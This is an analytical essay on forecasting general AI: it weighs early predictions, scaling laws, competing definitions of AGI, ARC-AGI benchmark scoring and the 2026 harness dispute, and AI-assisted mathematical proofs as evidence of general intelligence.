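| A computer will be world chess champion | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Not by 1967, though AI has since proved major theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's Levent Alpoge proved with Claude in November 2026 |
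| A computer will write music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | Depends on which critics count |
| Most psychological theories will be programs or "qualitative statements" | Hard to fail, because almost any theory in words is a qualitative statement |

Mitchell collects several bolder forecasts, including Simon's claim in the 1960s that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1961 Shannon expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious.

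In emails with Rapaport about the chess forecast, Simon called all four of his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He had a point about the direction of progress, since computers later mastered chess and proved theorems. But each prediction included a deadline, and missing it by decades meant that he had badly misjudged how hard the problems were.

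The critics' record is mixed too. *AI prediction case study 2* finds that Dreyfus's 1965 paper was right that progress would stall, largely for the right reasons, but went too far in suggesting that computers might be near their limit. One reader of the case study gave Dreyfus less credit, arguing that someone who always answers "no" to questions about AI can build up a good record without any insight. Similarly, if 75 per cent of the items in a data set belong to class A, a program that always answers "A" is right 75 per cent of the time without having learned anything.

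Mitchell applied the fallacy to deep learning. People had hailed Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and GPT-3 in turn as first steps towards something general, and she expected the cycle of optimism and disappointment to continue. Richard Ngo, in a forum discussion also titled *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), objected that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence because of its few-shot learning. A user could put a few examples of a new task in the prompt, such as three English words with their French translations, and the model would continue the pattern without further training. A chess program cannot take on new tasks in this way. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* accepts that the fallacy is real but likewise calls GPT-3 partly general, putting it at 1 per cent of general intelligence and chess at 0.001 per cent. Those figures are guesses, but breadth is a better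 reason than skill at one game to expect further progress towards general intelligence.

Some "first steps" have also led where the optimists said they would. In *The First-Step Fallacy*, Bergstrom and West's first example of the reasoning they reject is the claim that language models can't do mathematics yet but will only get better. The models did get better, going from failing at sums to proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Bergstrom and West were right that past progress doesn't guarantee more, but it can make more progress probable, depending on how regular the trend is and how far ahead someone projects it.

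### Scaling laws

The most regular trend in deep learning concerns loss, a model's average error when it predicts the next token of new text. In an essay for Fortune (2025), Marcus recalls the OpenAI paper of 2020 that started much of the enthusiasm. It reported that loss falls smoothly with model size, data and computing power, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more useful formula:

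loss = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *A* and *B* are constants, and *E* is the error that remains no matter how large the model is, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. Doubling *N* multiplies the second term by 2<sup>−0.34</sup>, or 0.79, shrinking it by about 21 per cent. Doubling *D* shrinks the third term by about 18 per cent. Halving the second term takes nearly eight times as many parameters.

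With the constants from 2022, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has a predicted loss of 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936. Doubling its parameters reduces this to 1.919, an improvement of less than 1 per cent. Developers can therefore roughly estimate a model's loss before an expensive training run, whereas Simon had far less to base his predictions on in 1957.

In a New York Times essay quoted by Mind Matters (2025), Marcus points out that scaling laws, unlike the law of gravity, are hypotheses drawn from past trends. Still, a trend this long deserves some trust. His more serious objection, made in 2022 and repeated in Fortune, is that the quantities that scale are not the ones people care about. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any difficult ability. A single wrong symbol can ruin a proof while barely affecting that average.

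In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford showed that when an ability seems to appear suddenly as models grow, the scoring has often made a gradual improvement look like a jump. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and is marked correct only if every token is right. If the model's accuracy on each token rises from 90 to 95 to 99 per cent, and errors are independent, its score rises from 12 to 36 to 82 per cent.

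Developers can sometimes forecast a particular ability too. According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. In a counterexample from the same report, earlier models had got worse at a task about judging past decisions as they grew, but GPT-4 did much better. The 2022 formula also leaves out training with rewards, which has since produced much of the improvement in mathematics and programming.

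The reply to Mitchell is therefore partly right. Forecasting a model's loss from other measurements of loss isn't a first-step fallacy, and neither is forecasting a programming score from earlier programming scores. But forecasting general intelligence from either one requires assuming that as the loss or score improves, the system will also keep improving at everything else a person can do. The formula doesn't support that assumption, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of results.

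### What makes a good marker

A marker is an observable result that is more likely if a system is approaching general intelligence than if it is not. Many famous tests are poor markers because even people who doubt that AI is approaching general intelligence would expect a machine to pass. In March 2025, researchers at UC San Diego found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. But much simpler programs had already fooled judges with conversational tricks, and someone who thinks language models only imitate people would also expect them to do well on a test of imitation.

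People also have to define the marker in advance, including the deadline and what counts as success. Otherwise, supporters can pick whichever results went well, and critics can decide after a success that the task never required intelligence. Simon's chess prediction meets this condition, but his psychology prediction does not.

Developers also sometimes train a network on questions very similar to those in a test, and even without that preparation, a network may find a shortcut. Mitchell describes reading-comprehension tests on which the best machines beat people by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. The results led to headlines about computers reading better than humans. Testers can reduce the problem by rewording the questions, writing new ones of the same kind, keeping the test secret, or using a problem that nobody has solved.

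Finally, both success and failure must count. Supporters who explain every failure by saying that the next model will pass aren't treating the test as evidence, and neither are critics who would dismiss any success. One success would refute "machines will never do this", but no failure by a given date can refute "machines will do this eventually". If the claim includes a date, the result can prove either side wrong.

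An illustrative calculation shows how much the choice of marker matters. Suppose someone starts with even odds that current systems are approaching general intelligence. One test is easy, with a 0.9 chance of success if they are and 0.6 if they aren't. Another is hard, with chances of 0.6 and 0.1. Because the starting odds are even, the probability after a success is the first chance divided by the sum of the two:

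- easy test: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 per cent;
- hard test: 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 86 per cent.

Systems pass the easy test more often, but passing it raises the probability much less than passing the hard one. Failing the easy test lowers the probability further, to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20 per cent, compared with 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9) = 31 per cent for failing the hard one. This is why a blunder on something simple can reasonably worry people more than a failure to prove a theorem.

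Success on a second hard test with the same chances would raise the probability from 86 to 97 per cent, but only if the two results were independent. The results of two mathematics tests usually aren't, because a model that passes one will probably pass the other. People also disagree about the chances. A critic who gives the hard test a 0.5 chance of success even if AI is not approaching general intelligence would put the probability at 55 per cent after the first success, rather than 86. Writing these numbers down before the test helps, because people are tempted to revise them once they know the result.

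### Competing definitions

In 2008 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Whether he was right depends on how "human level" is defined.

Newell and Simon asked for action of human scope in any real situation, but they listed no tasks, so their standard gives no way to calculate a score. It is still demanding, because "any real situation" includes working in a stranger's kitchen as well as at a keyboard, and today's robots can't yet cope with whatever they might find in that kitchen.

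Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use the common abbreviation for artificial general intelligence and define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities, taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, and give each a tenth of the total. They leave out physical skills, and they reject profit as a measure because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57, made up as follows:

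| Ability | GPT-5's score out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| Reading and writing; mathematics | 10 each |
| General knowledge | 9 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 7 |
| Hearing and speech | 6 |
| Working memory; recall of stored knowledge; vision | 4 each |
| Speed | 3 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 |

These scores describe models from 2023 and 2025, and newer ones are much stronger in several of these areas. The zero for memory is harder to raise. Software around the model can save notes while the weights stay fixed, but Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds cover up the weakness. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare mental abilities. An employer who only wants the work done may not care whether the memory is in the weights or in a file.

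The total also depends on how the scores are combined, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn. A system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for memory would still have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models under different kinds of average, on the principle that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. On the same test results, GPT-5 scores above 50 per cent with an ordinary average and zero with a geometric mean.

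*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out another gap in the definition, which doesn't settle whether a system need only perform well when prompted or must also notice what needs doing, as a person with general intelligence does.

Early in 2026 four researchers at UC San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in Nature that current language models already have human-level intelligence. In the account by Johnson for the University of California, they start with what general intelligence does not require. No person is free of error or good at everything, so a machine needn't be either. It needn't resemble a human mind or surpass one, and it needs no ability to move, since nobody doubted Stephen Hawking's intelligence. They then sort the evidence into three tiers:

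1. ordinary literacy and conversation, as in the Turing test;
2. expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields;
3. revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

They conclude that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and no one requires more than that from a person as evidence of general intelligence. The recent mathematical proofs are early evidence for the third tier.

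Applying the same standard to people and machines is fair, but the same result can be weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine. A person who solves doctoral-level problems in several fields can almost certainly also learn a new job and remember it next month. Human abilities tend to occur together, so examiners can test a few and infer the rest. That inference is less reliable for models, since GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for forming new memories.

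Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that Chen and colleagues have changed the definition. They cite Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and object that success on benchmarks, which developers can prepare for, does not show that flexibility. In one of their examples, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment while the models stayed confident. This difference is useful to test for because it predicts where the models will go wrong.

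Their treatment of mathematics has held up less well. They argued that AI solved open problems mostly by recombining existing techniques, and that some of those problems had stayed open only because few people had tried them. Neither argument explains much about Alpoge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem mathematicians had worked on for more than 160 years.

Other replies object to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the Nature argument to functionalism, the theory that having a mind is a matter of what a system does. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that statistical training to predict tokens is already a sufficient explanation of what language models do. To establish general intelligence, he would want behaviour that this mechanism cannot fully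 explain. But everything a model does comes from its mechanism, so no result could meet that condition. The same reasoning would also rule out human intelligence once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain.

The verdicts differ as follows:

| Definition | What it asks for | Verdict on current systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newell and Simon | Human scope in any real situation | Not yet |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | All ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Not for GPT-5, mainly because of memory, vision and speed |
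| Legg and Hutter | Achieving goals in many environments | A matter of degree, with no pass mark |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's | Already there |

People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree about every test result. Their definitions also determine which future results would be most informative. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would make it most informative to see a model keep what it learns from one month to the next, while Newell and Simon's would favor a machine that copes in environments its builders never planned for. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, judges a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills.

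### What expert surveys can add

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Doubts about scaling are therefore common among specialists, but those who hold them may still expect AGI soon if they think the missing ideas will arrive quickly. The question's wording is also ambiguous, because a respondent could count training with rewards either as a current approach or as one of the new ideas that scaling needs.

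Surveys are weaker as evidence of what will happen. Mitchell reports that in 2016 and 2018 the typical AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2060, but individual answers varied widely. Respondents may also have defined human-level AI differently, and earlier researchers' predictions have a poor record. Most importantly, experts form their opinions from the same benchmark scores and demonstrations that everyone else can see. Someone who has already considered those results should adjust only a little for the survey, to the extent that respondents have private information or understand the results better.

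## Tests of learning in unfamiliar situations

In 2019 François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge or supplying huge amounts of practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. AlphaZero, for example, played millions of games against itself to master chess. Someone who becomes a strong player after a few thousand games has learned much more from each game. A fair comparison must also account for what each learner already knew at the start.

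The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its three ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure this with tasks that are new to the test-taker, so that stored knowledge helps as little as possible.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some unstated change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. Suppose one pair starts with a large red shape and a small blue one, and only the red shape remains. The rule could be "keep the red shape" or "keep the larger shape". If a second pair starts with a large blue shape and a small red one, and only the blue shape remains, the rule must be about size. ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025,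 takes more steps of reasoning. People usually need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered immediately did badly whatever their size. Scores rose in 2024, when models began to write out long reasoning and competitors began to adjust a network's weights during the test. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

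The foundation suspects that training on similar puzzles produced part of this rise. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles, check its solutions with a program and train it on the solutions that pass. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, the codes ARC data files use for those colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. Its training data must have included ARC data, but this doesn't show how much that helped.

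### Playing an ARC-AGI-3 game

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help.

One of the games, tu93, resembles a maze. A new player sees only coloured cells and has to press keys and watch what changes to find out which piece they control and what blocks its way. The level ends when the player achieves the goal, which may be the first clear sign of what the goal was. The game also has guards, so the player has to work out the rules of combat, and moving patrols, which can make a safe route unsafe. As in all the games, later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

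The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, but not that everybody can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

### How the scoring works

A system's score on a level depends on how many actions it took compared with people who were also playing for the first time:

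level score = (human actions / AI actions)<sup>2</sup>

If people needed 10 actions, an AI that also needs 10 scores 100 per cent, one that needs 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. The score squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions, so an AI that tries everything scores close to zero. In practice, ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human count to save money, so the AI that needs 100 actions would score nothing. Only actions in the game count, however long the model thinks between them.

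The foundation has since revised the scoring. At launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human figure came from the second-best of ten players, and a level's score could not exceed 1. The human figure is now the median result among players who finished the level. The cap is 1.15 in the version of the formula that *VISTA* (2026) gives, so a fast level can make up only slightly for a slow one.

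Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. An AI that matches people on the first four levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/21, or 48 per cent. If it takes twice as many actions as people on those four levels, it scores 12 per cent. A score of 60 per cent on the whole test therefore doesn't mean that the AI finished 60 per cent of the games.

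### The scores in 2026

The table gives results on hidden games. The standard harness keeps only a model's visible notes, while the other kind also keeps its private reasoning.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | All leading models tested | Under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
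| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal also reports that the best entry in that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition, where programs have to run offline, scored 72.56 per cent.

Before the scores rose, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. People should decide what a marker would show in advance, as he did, and the improvement was about as rapid as it could have been. In July, Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the line on the chart would put models at the top of the scale by the end of the year, and with reasoning preserved, they got there in September.

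With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. By the test's measure, it learned these games more efficiently than people do. This result contradicted ARC Prize's further expectation that AI would need many more actions than people even after it could finish the games.

The measure counts how much experience a player has of the game, but not how much thinking the player does. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, about $340 a game, while human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. I don't think the cost undermines the result, because Chollet's claim was that machines needed too much experience, and prices tend to fall. A more serious limit is that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have a definite end. ARC Prize gives this as a reason for not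 calling Astra AGI, and said at launch that a top score would not prove AGI. It is now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says will test whether a system can come up with new ideas and should appear in early 2027.

### The harness dispute

The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent comes from the harness, the software around the model. In July, OpenAI complained that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to keep working out the game again. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

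OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth as much output. This score isn't comparable with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, which came from hidden games that are harder, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two.

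ARC Prize had good reason to distrust harnesses, because people can put their own knowledge of the games into them. Researchers at Duke University built one while looking at three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game, TR87, but it scored 0 on a game called BP35 with or without the harness. ARC Prize also released a program that gets 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves. It wanted one interface for all companies, and it held that a real AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

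Chollet replied to OpenAI that a harness made for the benchmark is off limits, but that general settings available to any customer are fair if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects that OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the higher one. But the headline overstates the case, because preserving a model's own thoughts doesn't give it any knowledge of the games. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their earlier moves. The higher score is therefore better for comparing the model with people, while the standard score is better for comparing companies' models under identical conditions.

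Astra's other results also suggest that memory was the obstacle. With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every level of reasoning effort, including none. In the standard harness it scored 17.5 per cent at low effort but 35.2 per cent with reasoning switched off. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

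Elaborate harnesses made little difference to strong models in the programming tests. They make a large difference in these games, but by letting the model remember, not by adding rules about what to do. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, reports a similar jump for Opus 5, from an official score of 30.16 per cent to 99.95 per cent. That would be impressive on the hidden games but much less so on the public ones, which anyone can study.

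### Astra's symbolic notes

Astra invented a shorthand while it played. In a game called s5i5, the player clicks on controls that rotate coloured mechanisms or change their length. Astra's notes included "14+=(59,11)", which records where to click to lengthen the mechanism in colour 14, and plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it turned games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections.

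A supporter of Newell and Simon's hypothesis can point out that these notes fit their definition well. "14+" designates an operation because the system can use it to act on the game, and a plan is an expression built from such symbols. If a network trained without symbols starts writing them when it has to master something new, perhaps general intelligence needs them. A supporter of deep learning can reply that nobody wrote this notation into the model, which is the most important difference between Cyc and its successors. I think both are right, because the first claim is about the form of the knowledge and the second is about its source.

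Astra's work on tu93 supports Marcus's case for hybrids less than it may seem to. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote small programs for the game, including a maze solver and one that predicted the patrols. Combining a network with programs is neurosymbolic, but here the network wrote the programs. The replays show that Astra used symbols, but the notes don't prove that it needed them. To find out how much the symbols helped, ARC Prize would have to stop Astra from using them.

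Dreyfus's followers reply instead that the games, by design, leave out language, cultural symbols and anything that depends on having lived among people, which is most of what Dreyfus thought machines would lack. The remaining microworld consists of separate facts, so success in it may not extend to a stranger's kitchen. But the result counts against one of Dreyfus's arguments, that a machine would need somebody to specify what success is. Here the model has to find the goal for itself, although the game signals when a level is complete.

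### Whether the gains are general

The rule against special harnesses doesn't stop developers from training a model specifically for this kind of test. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, had scored only 1.5 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have rewarded the model for exploring and correcting itself in similar puzzles, but Anthropic has not explained the gain.

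The best evidence for this suspicion comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, although on ARC-AGI-3 it was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable-class models, which scored around 20 per cent. Its lead over Opus 4.8 was also far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning said he would expect this pattern from training on data of the same genre.

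Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, answered that one bad game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had also made broader, though much smaller, gains on Witness. He expects interactive reasoning to develop as programming did, with models mastering the best-known tests first and then a wider range as researchers add unusual cases.

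The July jump seems to have come partly from general improvement and partly, probably, from familiarity with this kind of game, so 30.2 per cent seems to overstate how much better the model had become at learning in general. Other tests also suggest both causes but don't show how much each contributed. James, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, describes his own ten-room adventure, which no model had finished before Opus 5 and in which the player turns one room by working a crank in another. In Quesma's puzzle-game test, Opus 5 was almost as good as Fable 5, while Grok 4.5, which did well on official benchmarks, did much worse when the task was slightly different.

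We can't judge from Opus 5's results on Witness how general the ability behind Astra's much higher score is. ARC Prize made the hidden games different from the public ones so that memorising the public ones would not be enough. Training on thousands of invented games might still teach a model habits that suit the genre, such as testing each control once and keeping a list of what it does. Those habits are useful elsewhere too, and people pick up similar ones from video games, so there may be no clear line between practice and general ability. A score on unfamiliar tasks in a format that developers had no chance to prepare for would be more informative.

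### How much data learning takes

Another marker is how much data a system needs in total. By their early teens, people have heard or read roughly 10 to 100 million words. The 70-billion-parameter model from 2022 trained on about a trillion, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times as many. If a system learned language and common sense from as few words as a child does, that would be strong evidence that it was learning in a way closer to ours.

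The comparison is rough because children also see, touch and ask questions, and evolution has prepared their brains for the task. A language model also learns medicine, law and dozens of languages from its trillion words, which no child does. Still, LeCun and Sutton are right that the gap is too large for these differences to explain fully.

It is also compatible with Astra's result. Pretraining is slow and wasteful, but a pretrained model can learn a new game in fewer moves than a person needs. Much of what looks like efficient learning may therefore come from an enormous amount of earlier learning. Chollet's original proposal would account for that earlier learning, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 formula counts only the moves.

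Results from small networks show that the amount of data a neural network needs is not fixed. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, including the test puzzles with their answers hidden, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter network, trained only on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them, that solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation set.

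These networks learn from very little data, but they can only solve ARC puzzles, and Cognizant's engineers designed theirs around the two-dimensional layout of the grids. Cognizant's network solved only about 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. The results weaken ARC-AGI-1 as a marker, because a system with no general abilities can now get a high score on it. They suggest that somebody could reduce the data a general system needs, but they are weaker evidence that anybody has done so.

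### Learning after deployment

People also keep what they learn. Someone who plays tu93 today will remember next week that the patrols move, and an employee gets better at a job over months. Astra learned each game only by adding to the text and stored reasoning it worked from, and its network did not change.

Better memory outside the weights can make up for some of this. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the ARC Prize's paper award by giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code. A company could keep such a record for years, and it would preserve facts well, such as which customer prefers which format. Whether it would preserve skills is less clear, since a person who had to rely on rereading notes about driving each morning would still drive like a beginner.

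Networks can change their weights while in use. The leading competition entries on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 and ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 both kept training during the test, and this method raised the best ARC-AGI-1 competition score to 53.5 per cent. But adapting to one batch of puzzles is much easier than learning for months without losing old skills, the problem Sutton and Javed hope to solve.

Researchers could adapt the ARC-AGI-3 format to test this by giving a system a hundred new games in a row and checking whether it needed fewer actions, relative to people, on the last ten than on the first ten. Because the designers made each game different, any improvement would have to come from getting better at exploring, not from remembering rules. Running the series with and without the system's notes would show whether the improvement was in the network or in the notes.

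## Evidence from mathematics, research and ordinary work

People have used AI to solve hundreds of open problems in mathematics since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Unlike a game designed for a test, which its designer already knows how to win, these problems had no known solutions for the models to memorise. But a computer can check a proof, and most human work has no such check, so success in mathematics might not carry over to much else.

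### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula overestimates that number by about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error in counting the primes below *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*, which is 1,000 when *x* is one million.

On 20 November Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released the proof he had found with an internal version of Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers had confirmed that Lean's standard library states the hypothesis correctly, that the files compile, that they prove exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept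 the proof. The third check matters because a valid proof of a slightly different theorem would pass the other three.

Alpöge played a substantial part in the work. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, called him and Claude a very skilled jockey on a very fast horse. In a letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and then guided Claude to a similar situation in the full problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. He also acknowledged a limited command of some of the mathematics, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026).

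An earlier step towards the hypothesis needed less skill from the person directing the AI. In August Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to work on the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. When Sumner told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 subordinate agents for a day and a half and found a new bound, though not a proof. Anthropic reports that he mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going".

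### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis needed even less human help. The hypothesis was a conjecture about how fast computers can solve 3-SAT problems. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies them all. With *n* variables there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> assignments, which is about a million for 20 variables and about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100. Cleverer methods avoid trying them all, but the hypothesis held that any method's running time must still grow at least as fast as 2<sup>*cn*</sup>, for some fixed *c* above zero. Refuting it requires an algorithm whose exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows.

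Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. An OpenAI model reached its own refutation on the same day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Because two companies' models succeeded separately, one lucky run is an unlikely explanation.

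Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, told The Standard (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026) that he felt vindicated. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two researchers who proposed it, would have preferred the discovery to come from a person who could explain their thinking.

### What the surprise is worth

People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test of AI, which is one feature of a good marker. They also expected a proof to take much longer. Mowshowitz reports that a week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected one around 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the announcement.

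A surprising result is evidence of generality only if people who think AI is approaching general intelligence had more reason to expect it than doubters did. If the first group would have given a proof in 2026 a 5 per cent chance, and doubters 2 per cent, the proof should take someone from 50 to 71 per cent confidence that AI is approaching general intelligence. If both groups would have said 2 per cent, the proof should change nobody's view, however surprising it is. Its value as evidence therefore depends on whether a narrow system could also have produced it, and this is the point Gary Marcus disputes.

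### Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue

In October OpenAI published several hundred mathematical results from an unreleased model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the model might be a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data "with no generality whatsoever". He complained that nobody outside OpenAI could tell which, because the company had not disclosed how the system worked or how often it failed.

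By 22 November he leaned towards the second reading. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but compared it to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, a special-purpose feat that led to little outside chess. He argued that the proof depended on three things that a field like medicine lacks:

- an exceptional mathematician who guided the work for months;
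- Lean, which can tell whether each step is valid;
- mathlib, Lean's library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, which people had built over years.

The first point holds for the Riemann proof but not for 3-SAT, where the model found the core algorithm without guidance. The second point is the strongest. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains that models improved quickly at mathematics partly because answers are either right or wrong, which lets the models learn from their mistakes. No program can mark a treatment plan or a negotiation in the same way.

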